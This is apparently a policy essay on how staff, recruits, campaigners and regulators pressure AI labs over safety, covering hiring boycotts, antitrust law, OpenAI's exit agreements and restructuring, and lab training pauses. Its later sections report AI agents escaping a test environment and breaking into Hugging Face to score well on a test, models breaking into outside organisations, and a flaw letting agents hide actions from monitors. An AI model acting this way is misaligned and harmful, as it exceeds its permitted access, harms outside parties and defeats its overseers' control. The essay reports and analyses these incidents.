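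Mowshowitz answered that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue, and that public resignations clearly work. The reaction to Coxon is stronger evidence that resignations get attention than that they change companies. Understanding AI expected that nobody would force the labs to change in the following months, though some lab leaders had signalled that they might slow down if their rivals did.

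The two men's disagreement depends partly on how likely a pause is. Someone who thinks a pause is likely can accept weaker safety teams in exchange for more public alarm, while someone who expects the race to continue has more reason to keep worried people in the labs.

### Criticising people who have already joined

A hiring boycott can't be formally enforced, so it relies on pressure from friends and colleagues. *Please don't criticize EAs who "sell out" to OpenAI and Anthropic*, a post on the forum for effective altruists (EAs), asked the community not to apply that pressure to safety staff. It recommends criticising organisations and leaving individuals' career choices alone unless they ask for advice. The post argues that outsiders rarely know a person's reasons and that people resent unsolicited feedback. It also argues that nobody knows which approach to AI safety will succeed, so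 hostility between those inside and outside the labs would divide people with a common aim.

Many readers took this as a defence of everyone who worked at a lab, and a correction added to the post limited the defence to safety staff. The replies were still mostly critical. One commenter said that most of a person's effect on the world probably comes from their job, so a movement devoted to doing good could hardly treat jobs as private. Another argued that politely telling lab employees about one's concerns is a way to find out whether they have good answers. Several doubted that a "safety" job title was a sufficient defence, since a lab could give that title to people whose work mainly improved its products.

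The plea and the replies are easier to reconcile than their tone suggests. A private conversation gives an employee information that might change a decision, and the post accepted that people could tell safety staff that their approach seemed ineffective. General hostility is less informative, and it may leave lab employees with few friends outside the company. 80,000 Hours advises staff to keep such friends, because people whose whole social circle depends on the lab's success will find it harder to judge the lab fairly or to leave.

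### Three earlier refusals

Scientists and students tried refusing to do contested work long before AI labs became a target. We can use their record to test, roughly, whether refusal deprives an organisation of people it needs.

In 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, which critics called Star Wars, a plan to shield the United States from nuclear missiles. Two years later physicists at Cornell University and the University of Illinois circulated a pledge not to seek or accept the programme's research money. They thought the shield would not work and would provoke an arms race. In May 1986 the organisers reported about 6,500 signatures, 3,700 from professors and senior researchers and 2,800 from graduate students. The signatories included 57 per cent of the professors in the country's top 20 physics departments.

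The programme did not run short of researchers. Its officials said they received thousands of applications from universities. Most of the money went to defence contractors and government laboratories anyway, and spending rose from $1.4 billion in 1985 to more than $3 billion in 1987. Many signatories gave up little because they had never depended on military funding.

The pledge may have had more influence as expert opinion than as a boycott. Congress gave Reagan $2.75 billion of the $3.7 billion he requested for 1986, and sceptical members could point out that most leading physicists did not want to take part in the plan. But those members also worried about the cost and about existing arms treaties. In 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, the Clinton administration renamed the programme and concentrated on shorter-range missiles. The scientists were right to doubt that a complete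 shield was near, but the end of the Cold War explains this shift better than their refusal.

The pledge against Palantir had a clearer demand. In September 2019 more than 1,200 students at 17 American universities promised not to work for the company until it ended its contracts with ICE, the immigration agency. Mijente, an immigrant rights group, helped organise them. Palantir had renewed one of those contracts for about $49 million the month before. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, defended the work.

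Palantir kept the agency as a customer and continued to grow. Its workforce rose from about 2,400 in mid-2020 to 3,900 at the end of 2024, and in 2025 it won another contract with the agency, worth about $30 million, for software to track migrants. When Palantir listed its shares in 2020, it warned investors that activists' criticism might cause dissatisfaction among employees. Companies list even unlikely risks in such documents, so the warning does not show that the students did any damage. Karp has promoted Palantir's willingness to work with Western governments, which may have attracted people who agreed with him in place of those who refused to work there.

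Of the three cases, only Facebook's has figures on job offers, and nobody organised the candidates' refusals. In March 2018 the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the personal data of tens of millions of Facebook users. Former Facebook recruiters told the broadcaster CNBC in May 2019 that many more candidates had since turned the company down. They said the acceptance rate for its offers to graduates of leading universities had fallen from 85 per cent in the 2017–18 academic year to between 35 and 55 per cent by December 2018. Facebook said the figures were wrong.

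If the recruiters were right, Facebook had to make nearly twice as many offers to fill the same number of posts. Filling 100 posts takes about 118 offers at an acceptance rate of 85 per cent, and about 222 at 45 per cent, the middle of the later range. Yet Facebook's workforce grew by 36 per cent in the year to March 2019, to almost 38,000. The company could make more offers, choose weaker candidates or recruit elsewhere. Rivals' pay and a fall in Facebook's share price during 2018 may also have put candidates off.

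Facebook did change some practices. In early 2019 it began to tie employees' bonuses partly to progress on social problems. Employees' unease may have contributed to that change, but nothing published connects it to the rejected offers. That July, a regulator forced Facebook to accept a $5 billion penalty and closer supervision of its handling of personal data.

None of these refusals caused a shortage that stopped the work. An AI lab could be more vulnerable if a boycott reached the few researchers it cannot easily replace. But the missile-defence pledge had support from a majority of the leading departments in the relevant science, and the programme still had enough applicants. To cause such a shortage, a boycott of AI labs would need either wider support or a much more carefully chosen target.

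### Would a hiring ban deter people from joining?

Some critics of the labs would go further and adopt a hiring ban, but no AI safety organisation seems to have announced one. A small organisation could apply one privately, and rejected applicants might never learn why.

The best-known moves have been from labs to outside organizations. 80,000 Hours cites Jade Leung, once OpenAI's head of governance, who became chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute. A strict ban on hiring former lab employees would have deprived the institute of Leung's knowledge of how a lab works. 80,000 Hours also mentions Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who founded the AI Futures Project and co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how AI might develop.

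Anyone considering a hiring ban has to allow for the different choices facing people who have yet to join a lab and people who already work at one. The table uses invented numbers to follow one worried researcher over a ten-year career. She gives each year of work a score that combines pay, interest and the good she thinks she is doing. Each of her first two years at a lab scores 10, while she is learning, and each later year there scores 7. A year at a safety organisation scores 9, and a year in another technology job scores 6.

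| Her options | No ban | Every safety organisation has a ban |
|---|---|---|
| **Before joining, over ten years** | | |
| Go straight to a safety organisation | 90 | 90 |
| Join the lab for two years, then take the best option left | 92 | 76 |
| **After two years at the lab, per year** | | |
| Stay | 7 | 7 |
| Leave for the best job open to her | 9 | 6 |

Without a hiring ban, a researcher might join a lab for two years and then leave. If she knows about the ban in advance, she goes straight to a safety organisation, as the ban's supporters intend. But if she is already at the lab when the ban begins, it gives her a reason to stay. The lab keeps a researcher it would otherwise have lost, and she is less free to object because being dismissed would now do her more harm.

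A safety organisation's ban on hiring people who have worked at a lab deters the recruits who care most about safety, but has no effect on those who would never want to work for such an organisation. Like urging people not to join, it therefore shifts the lab's staff towards people who care less about safety.

An organisation could limit the damage by announcing that the rule applied only to people who joined a lab after a certain date. Current lab staff could then still leave for a job at the organisation, but later recruits could not. A rule against hiring anyone still at a lab after a deadline would encourage current employees to leave in time, but only if they could find other jobs. Barnes has pointed out that organisations working on neglected problems may lack the managers to absorb more people, even when the problems need more work. If several hundred researchers left a lab before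 such a deadline, many would probably not find jobs in AI safety.

Employers who refuse to hire former lab staff could also exempt people who left for the right reasons. Exemptions make it easier for more people to leave, but each has its own difficulties.

| Exemption | Who benefits | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Resigned in protest | People like Coxon | Leaves out those whom the lab dismissed, such as Korbak, Wang and Balesni |
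| Criticised the lab in public | Coxon, and also Korbak, Wang and Balesni | Leaves out people bound by secrecy or non-disparagement agreements |
| Worked only on safety or security | Safety staff who left quietly | Leaves out Coxon, and depends on job titles |
| Left and gave up any shares | Anyone who makes a clean break | Does little to deter people from joining for a few years |

To exempt people who left a lab in protest, an employer has to judge their motives. People often leave for several reasons at once, including tiredness, a quarrel with a manager or a better offer. Once the exemption is known, everyone who leaves has an incentive to say they left in protest. The employer could instead require a public statement, which is easier to check, but this would punish people for obeying a contract that forbids one. Before May 2024, OpenAI staff who signed its exit agreement could not say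 that the agreement existed, so an employer could not have known whether a former employee was silent because of the agreement or because they had no complaint.

A hiring ban that exempted safety workers would reward the people many critics regard as the labs' best excuse. It would also exclude someone like Coxon, whose warning carried weight because he had worked on the models themselves.

The exemption for people who give up their shares comes closest to a concern many employers already have. 80,000 Hours warns that governments and independent evaluators may worry about an applicant's time at a lab, particularly if the applicant still has a financial stake in it. An evaluator could require new staff to sell their shares and keep them off assessments of their old employer for a year or two. This rule would protect the evaluator's independence without discouraging anyone from quitting a lab,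 since people could comply after they leave. It would put little pressure on the lab.

### One employer's rule and a joint agreement

A hiring ban by one small organisation cannot deter many people from joining a lab, because they can later apply to other employers. Supporters of a ban therefore have a reason to seek agreement among employers. In the United States, such an agreement could be illegal, even though each employer might lawfully adopt the same rule alone.

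Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an 1890 competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An employer that decides by itself not to hire former OpenAI staff has made no such agreement. It must still obey discrimination law, but that generally protects characteristics such as race, sex and religion, not previous employment. If several employers agree on whom to refuse, however, they restrict competition for workers, because someone rejected by one of them loses the chance to be hired by another.

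In 2010 the US Department of Justice brought an antitrust suit against Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar over promises not to approach one another's employees, and the companies settled. Employees then brought their own case, arguing that the promises had held down their pay, and in 2015 Adobe, Apple, Google and Intel settled it for $415 million. A joint hiring ban would go further than those promises, because companies would reject even people who applied on their own initiative.

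Good intentions might not protect the organisations legally. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineers' association whose members had agreed not to compete on price. The engineers argued that competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The court held that they could not defend the agreement by claiming that competition itself was unsafe. Employers who said that free movement between labs and safety organisations endangered humanity would risk the same ruling. Charitable status would not automatically protect them either, because competition law covers the commercial dealings of nonprofits, which usually include hiring.

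Safety organisations could defend a hiring ban as a political boycott. In 1982 the Supreme Court held that the constitutional right to free speech protected Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, who had boycotted white merchants to demand civil rights. In 1990, however, the court refused that protection to lawyers in Washington who had jointly declined to represent poor defendants until the government raised their fees. Safety organisations might not stand to gain financially as the lawyers did, but they would be employers closing off jobs, whereas the Mississippi boycotters were customers. No court appears to have ruled on a ban of this kind, so its legality is uncertain.

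Organisations could independently adopt similar hiring bans without breaking the law. A court would look for signs of coordination, such as emails in which directors promised to adopt a ban if others did. A large funder that made the ban a condition of its grants could create the same legal problem, especially if it assured each recipient that the others had accepted.

People who jointly refuse to join a lab are legally safer than employers who jointly refuse to hire. American law broadly exempts workers' collective action over their own labour from competition law, and a student pledge with a political aim is very different from price-fixing. Astral Codex Ten makes a related point about current lab employees, noting that deals between unions attract less antitrust scrutiny than deals between companies. Two people with knowledge of the matter told The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’*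 (2026) that companies feared competition cases if they agreed among themselves to slow AI development.

### Refusing tobacco money

Medical journals and universities have faced a similar question about the tobacco industry. The American Thoracic Society's journals stopped publishing research paid for by tobacco companies in 1995. *PLOS Medicine* followed in 2010, and the *BMJ* and several of its sister journals in 2013. Their editors argued that the industry had used research for decades to create doubt about the harm its products caused. A US federal judge had reached much the same conclusion in 2006, finding that the major American tobacco companies had committed fraud. Critics of the AI labs have no comparable court finding.

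Universities were more divided. In 2001 Richard Smith, then editor of the *BMJ*, resigned an unpaid professorship at the University of Nottingham because it had accepted £3.8 million from British American Tobacco. The university kept the money. Smith still let the *BMJ* publish tobacco-funded studies, on the principle that readers could judge the work if they knew who had paid for it. In 2007 the University of California's governing board rejected a complete ban on tobacco funding after opponents appealed to academic freedom, and instead required a special review of each funding proposal.

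In 2017 the cigarette maker Philip Morris International promised almost $1 billion over 12 years to a new research body, the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. In January 2018 the heads of 17 public health schools in the United States and Canada jointly announced that they would not take the foundation's money. Philip Morris later reduced its payments and ended the arrangement in 2023. The schools' refusal may have made the foundation less useful to the company by denying it respectable partners, though other public health bodies, including the World Health Organization, had also shunned the foundation.

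The journals' rules did not stop tobacco companies from doing research or publishing it elsewhere. But the editors mainly wanted to keep their own journals reliable, which they could do without changing the industry. An AI safety organisation could pursue the same aim by refusing labs' grants or free computing power, or by declining to publish studies that a lab had paid for and controlled.

Most of these rules also apply to the funding of a particular study, and seldom to a scientist's whole career. Cancer Research UK, a large medical charity, comes closer to judging people, since it refuses to support researchers whose teams take tobacco money, but they can become eligible again by giving up the money. Someone who has worked at OpenAI cannot undo having worked there, so a permanent hiring ban offers no reward for leaving.

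## Campaigns for safety commitments at AI labs

The AI safety community's clearest success came at OpenAI in May 2024, over the papers the company gave departing employees to sign.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI lost several prominent safety researchers in spring 2024, partly over an unkept promise about computing power. In July 2023 it had said it would give its Superalignment team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never received it. When Jan Leike resigned that month, he complained that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power for crucial research. His resignation did not get the team more, because OpenAI disbanded it. Before the end of May, the board set up a Safety and Security Committee that included Sam Altman.

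On 17 May Vox revealed that departing OpenAI staff had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo had left in April without signing, and estimated that the shares he expected to lose made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth.

Altman wrote the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares, that he had not known about the clause and that he was embarrassed. Vox then published company documents that Altman had signed, which gave OpenAI the power to take back earned shares. Within about a week of the first article, OpenAI was telling former employees that it would not cancel their shares and no longer held them to the ban on criticism, unless the ban also bound OpenAI. It also removed the ban from its standard exit papers.

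This concession does well on the five tests. OpenAI released former employees in writing, so they could see that it had followed through. The concession still seemed to hold more than two years later, when Korbak, Wang and Balesni publicly criticised the company about a week after their dismissal. OpenAI had shown no sign of abandoning the agreements before the article appeared. However, the practice survived at other companies. Anthropic admitted in July 2024 that it had put similar clauses in some severance agreements, and said it would not enforce them. DeepMind's contracts still contained such a clause in 2026.

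OpenAI had little to lose by retreating quickly. In the leverage formula, V was close to zero, because the clauses brought in no revenue and the company said it had never used its power over the shares. B was large because most people at OpenAI held shares and expected to leave some day, so the threat alarmed even employees who had no particular fear of AI, and recruits could read about it too. By contrast, giving the Superalignment team its computing power would have taken resources from products, and the researchers who resigned over that issue won no concession.

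In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI labs published the "right to warn" letter. They asked labs to end bans on criticism, to let staff take concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent body, and not to punish anyone who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline. In October of that year, it published its policy on raising concerns. No leading lab is known to have accepted the demand about confidential information. Managers had a serious objection to it, because each employee would in effect decide when the duty of confidentiality ended, and a leak about a dangerous model might help a thief or a rival. Whistleblower laws have since given some staff legal protection when they report to officials, but not when they go to newspapers.

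### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI capped investors' returns from its commercial arm, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit that controlled the business. In December 2024 the company announced that the commercial arm would become a public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider a public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit would keep a large stake and spend its money on charitable work, but would no longer control the business.

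Conceding on the restructuring would be expensive for OpenAI. SoftBank, a Japanese investor, agreed in March 2025 to lead a $40 billion investment in the company, but could withhold at least $10 billion if the restructuring was not complete by the end of the year.

Twelve former employees filed a brief against the plan in Elon Musk's lawsuit in April 2025. Later that month, about ten former employees joined the AI pioneer and Nobel prizewinner Geoffrey Hinton and others in an open letter, *Not For Private Gain*, to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. A coalition of Californian charities was also lobbying against the plan.

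OpenAI is headquartered in California and incorporated in Delaware, and each state's attorney general supervises charities there. Either could have gone to court to stop the nonprofit from giving up control of its assets. The former employees had no such power and no work to withhold from OpenAI, so their best chance was to persuade the two attorneys general.

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Its chairman, Bret Taylor, attributed the decision to conversations with civic leaders and with the two attorneys general.

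OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October on terms that both officials accepted. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the company and the right to appoint and remove its directors. The Foundation's safety committee could stop the release of a model, and the company's directors had to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' interests, when deciding on safety and security. In exchange, OpenAI removed the caps on investors' returns, so the Foundation gave up its claim to any profits above them. Those profits would have been enormous if AI proved as valuable as OpenAI hoped.

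The campaign therefore won part of what it wanted. Its gains should last longer than Google's AI Principles did, because OpenAI made its promises to officials who can sue it. But nobody yet knows whether the Foundation would overrule the company. All but one of the Foundation's directors also joined the company's board, and when the old board used its power in November 2023, the staff revolt reversed its decision within days.

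The attorneys general probably deserve most of the credit. They were already examining the plan before the open letter, and Musk was contesting it in court. Former employees could tell the officials from experience that OpenAI had used the nonprofit's control to recruit people and win their trust. The public record does not show how much that evidence influenced them.

### Hunger strikes and late safety documents

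Street protesters could not withhold labour and had no regulator on their side. In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office and continued for about a month. Michaël Trazzi started another outside DeepMind in London, where Denys Sheremet joined him. Trazzi stopped after about a week because of his health, and Sheremet stopped after just over two weeks.

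Trazzi asked only that Demis Hassabis say publicly that DeepMind would stop releasing more powerful models if the other leading companies agreed to do the same. Hassabis could have said so without changing anything, since the others were unlikely to agree. Neither DeepMind nor Anthropic gave the strikers a public answer. In January 2026 an interviewer at Davos asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if everyone else joined it, and he said he thought so. That was close to what Trazzi had asked for, but no evidence links the answer to the strike. Members of another group, Stop AI, repeatedly blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices, and police arrested some of them. OpenAI made no known concession to the group.

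Complaints about safety documents had slightly more effect. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and 15 other companies promised to be open about how they tested their most capable models. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's abilities and test results. It published a short one about three weeks later. PauseAI, a campaign group, protested outside DeepMind's offices in June, and in August it organised a letter in which 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking its promise. Google said it was meeting its commitments.

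xAI, Musk's lab, released Grok 4 that July without any such document. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it in public, and xAI published a model card in August. Criticism may have hurried both companies into publishing, but the documents came too late for anyone deciding whether to use the models at launch. California's law on frontier AI has required the largest developers to publish a report with each new frontier model since January 2026. A company that is late now risks a fine, which no protester could impose.

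### Anthropic's pause pledge

In September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards could not keep up with their abilities. No campaign had forced it to make this pledge. Its leaders wrote the pledge themselves and presented it as a model for the industry, which makes it a favourable test of whether voluntary commitments last.

Anthropic withdrew the pledge on 24 February 2026, after two years and five months. Under the new policy, it would not hold back development unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that he did not think anyone would benefit if Anthropic stopped training while its rivals carried on. He could reasonably argue that the world would be no safer if less careful companies took the lead. Anthropic also promised to publish regular risk reports and a plan for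 improving its safeguards. Outsiders can check these promises more easily than one about a future emergency.

Critics replied that a promise to pause is only useful when pausing would hurt the company, and that Anthropic had dropped its promise as that point came closer. Anthropic is not known to have paused under the old policy, so the change may have made little practical difference at first. But in the same week, the company was willing to lose its defence business over limits on how the Pentagon used Claude. If managers willing to do that would not commit to pausing while rivals moved ahead, campaigners should not expect a similar promise from another lab to last under the same pressure.

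### "Pacing the Frontier"

The problem of rivals carrying on also prompted *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter of about 150 words from employees of several AI companies, published in late July. The signatories warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and that AI could then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace. An early count found 1,171 signatures, and the letter's website listed 1,386 by September. Jasmine Wang, who coined the term "pacing", guessed that this was 8 to 10 per cent of all staff at the leading labs, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

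Many managers also signed, including Dario Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, Meta's chief AI scientist, and DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Their names made it safer for junior staff to sign. But a letter signed by a chief executive can put little pressure on him, and this one was closer to joint lobbying than a staff campaign. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

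OpenAI told CNN that it agreed with potentially pacing AI and hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic said it was "glad to see broad agreement". Meta declined to comment, and Google did not immediately respond (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*).

The companies gave up almost nothing by endorsing the letter, because it asked the government to act and did not ask any lab to slow down. Any eventual limit would also bind their rivals. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praised the wording because it let people sign if they only wanted the means to slow AI in future, and because it avoided the word "pause" and any mention of extinction. The signatories still disagreed about deliberate pacing. The Decoder quotes Danny Sawyer of Google, who thought it might do more harm than good but preferred having a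 plan to panicking in a crisis.

The US government has since done a little of what the letter requested. In September it agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and it persuaded technology companies to sign a voluntary accord on AI safety. Neither is an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development, and nothing published so far shows that the letter led to either.

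### The incidents and the pauses

About a week before the letter appeared, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code, while trying to do well on a cybersecurity test. METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI systems, investigated and published a report in August on how large numbers of AI agents had worked together in the attack.

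OpenAI and Anthropic then interrupted some of their training. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported the first of OpenAI's pauses on 18 August. According to OpenAI's own account, *Path to Astra*, its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic announced its August measures in the post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Several of the interruptions affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success.

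| Company and month | Work that stopped | Length | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning for models due for release | Two weeks | Break-in at Hugging Face |
| Anthropic, August | Riskier reinforcement learning, and outside cybersecurity tests | Several weeks for the training | Its models had broken into outside organisations during tests |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model had reached the internet |
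| Anthropic, November | Initial training of its next flagship model | At least six weeks | No incident, according to the company |

The first three pauses followed security failures so closely that these failures were almost certainly the main cause. OpenAI said it used the September pause to fix its defences. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws. OpenAI repaired these and resumed training on 1 October. An engineer worried about a break-in would have recommended much the same steps without a letter campaign.

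When Amodei called for a slower pace on 12 September, he also gave the incidents more weight than he gave the staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he had been convinced by AI's growing role in building its successors and by the agents at Hugging Face, which had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. He borrowed the letter's title but did not mention any demand from his own employees or Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic days earlier.

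A chief executive has reasons not to credit a departing critic, so the silence proves little. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, says that Amodei and Altman endorsed pacing after Coxon resigned. But Amodei had already signed the July letter, and Altman had said in a podcast that month that developers might have to slow down. Coxon's warning therefore cannot have given them the idea, though the attention it received may have led them to make specific promises sooner.

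Staff had more influence on how people understood the incident. Tomek Korbak, OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation, said he had complained internally that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI allowed a limited inquiry. The resulting report alarmed Coxon, who resigned within days. As in Microsoft's dispute over Unit 8200, insiders helped outsiders obtain evidence that embarrassed the company.

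Amodei (2026) has since argued, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that recruits influence labs too. He wrote that he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. Once a few have done so, he claimed, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. If he is right, a hiring boycott could work better when people who refuse jobs explain why. However, he named no practice that a rival had adopted this way, and the story makes Anthropic look good. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, pointed out that applicants may mention safety because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

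### The dismissals at OpenAI

Mikita Balesni, one of the most influential safety researchers at OpenAI, spent the summer trying to get the labs to agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read. He shared a proposal with colleagues and discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model used a technique that revealed less of its thinking. The company looked for the source of the leak, and its security staff asked Balesni and two other influential safety researchers, Korbak and Wang, to unlock their personal phones. OpenAI dismissed all three about a week later.

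OpenAI said Balesni, Korbak and Wang had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that the investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what they had described in their letter. It also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026). Balesni and Korbak said the company had objected to their using disappearing messages to talk to an outside safety researcher. Wang said OpenAI had told her she was dismissed for opening an executive's email, which she said she had done by accident and reported at once. All three denied leaking anything.

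OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether it punished the researchers for their views. Korbak said that former colleagues were now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outside organisations. He has an interest in saying so, but employees could easily become afraid if they didn't know exactly which rule the three had broken. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to write down how staff may work with outside researchers, which would take little effort and be easy to check.

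OpenAI's research leaders agreed with the three that the whole industry needed to make a commitment on unreadable reasoning. That wording lets OpenAI wait for other companies to commit. By late October, Balesni's campaign had won sympathy from senior people, but no known limit on what OpenAI could build.

### Evaluators inside the labs

The most definite promise made in September was to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they could check a company's safety practices and report incidents. Amodei committed Anthropic to this, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI on the day the essay appeared.

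In October Anthropic announced that METR staff would get office space, hardware and access to internal systems. It told employees to share information with them, except for a few categories it considered too likely to leak, such as the design of its models. The exception is understandable, but it covers the subject Balesni wanted outsiders to scrutinize.

OpenAI ran a pilot with METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. METR said OpenAI had removed some findings from the published version. The evaluators still reported several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI said it had fixed all those affecting the safeguards on its working systems, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

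On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

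In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of organisations but argued that the agreements fell short of Altman's promise. The agreements give each evaluator selected access for a particular study, rather than the general access an employee has. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the September promise. It called them a first phase, so it may still go further.

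Korbak and colleagues had urged OpenAI in October to keep its promise about evaluators. Their letter may have made it more awkward for the company to back out, but OpenAI said at the time that it was already finalising the contracts. Anthropic's example probably had more influence, because Altman had made his promise in direct response to it.

### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic's latest pause is the least attributable to security incidents. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had postponed the initial training of its next flagship model from November to January to improve its safeguards first. He said no incident had led to the delay. Anthropic also adopted a trial rule that it would wait 14 days after training a model before using it to research the abilities of the next one, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Amodei wants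 the law to require every leading lab to wait 60 to 90 days.

The delay probably sets Anthropic back somewhat, because a later start usually means a later product. *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that the company continued its smaller research projects, which will make up for some of the lost time. The public has only Anthropic's word that it would otherwise have started in November. Anthropic had listed its shares eleven days before the announcement and raised $81.3 billion, so it could wait more easily than a lab short of money.

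Anthropic's staff published no demand for this delay, although the company may have been responding to concerns they raised privately. Amodei presented the delay as his own choice and also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". People who want the labs to stop have therefore not won that argument even at Anthropic, which has delayed its main project.

Other companies can use the six weeks to catch up. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, opposed a slowdown, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings*. Within hours of Amodei's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. UA.News reported no matching delay at OpenAI. Amodei has said Anthropic will wait longer if its security is not good enough by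 January.

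## Choosing a target and counting the costs of pressure

Anthropic was the only lab to delay its next flagship model. Campaigners who want more delays can press Anthropic again, because its managers seem to listen, or they can press a lab that has promised less and may ignore them.

### Which lab to press

The most reckless lab has the most to change, so a success there would matter more. Pressing a lab that has already made promises may also teach managers that promises attract further demands. But a campaign needs leverage, and the AI safety community has little at a lab that employs few of its members and does not recruit on a reputation for safety. Anthropic has more to lose if worried researchers stop believing in it, but it may already be the most careful of the leading labs.

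Some campaigners reject this ranking. Felix de Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US, complained in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that part of the community still divides AI companies into "good guys" and "bad guys", although all of them are in the same dangerous race. The labs' records partly support him. Anthropic gave up its defence business to keep two limits on Claude, but dropped its pledge to pause training the same week. Campaigners therefore have to compare the labs on the specific demand they are making.

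Personal ties can also distort the choice of target. One forum writer who favoured boycotting ChatGPT in early 2026 doubted that a large funder of AI safety work could help pay for the campaign, because the funder had a conflict of interest over Anthropic. A campaign against OpenAI looks less principled if its organisers have friends at a competitor or money invested in one.

An invented example shows when it helps to press the more careful lab. Two labs, Careful and Reckless, each do half of the world's most advanced AI work. The chance of a catastrophe in a given year would be 4 per cent if Careful did all of the work and 10 per cent if Reckless did. Total risk is the average of these two figures, weighted by each lab's share of the work, so it starts at 7 per cent. A campaign then persuades Careful to adopt safer methods, which cut its figure to 2 per cent but slow it down, and Reckless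 takes the business that Careful loses.

| | Careful's share of the work | Risk if Careful did it all | Reckless's share of the work | Risk if Reckless did it all | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the campaign | 50% | 4% | 50% | 10% | **7.0%** |
| Careful concedes and loses a little business | 45% | 2% | 55% | 10% | **6.4%** |
| Careful concedes and loses a lot of business | 30% | 2% | 70% | 10% | **7.6%** |

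The same concession lowers total risk in one case and raises it in the other. With these numbers, the campaign does harm if Careful loses more than 12.5 percentage points of the work. A failed campaign can also do harm. If Careful refuses to change but loses 5 points because recruits go to Reckless, total risk rises to 7.3 per cent.

Suppose the campaigners could instead persuade Reckless to cut its figure from 10 to 8 per cent without losing any business. Total risk would fall to 6 per cent, a better result than any in the table. But if they were certain to win the cheap concession at Careful, Reckless would be the better target only if they had at least a 60 per cent chance of success there.

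Campaigners can estimate how much business a lab would lose by making a concession, although nobody knows the real numbers. A lab would lose almost no business by letting former staff speak freely, but it could lose a great deal by pausing training for a long time. Demanding a long pause therefore carries a much greater risk of helping a more reckless rival.

### When a rival takes over the work

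Managers often defend contested work by arguing that if their lab refuses it, the customer will still want it and another company will do it, perhaps with less care. In their view, refusing only changes who does the work, and the lab loses any influence over how it is done.

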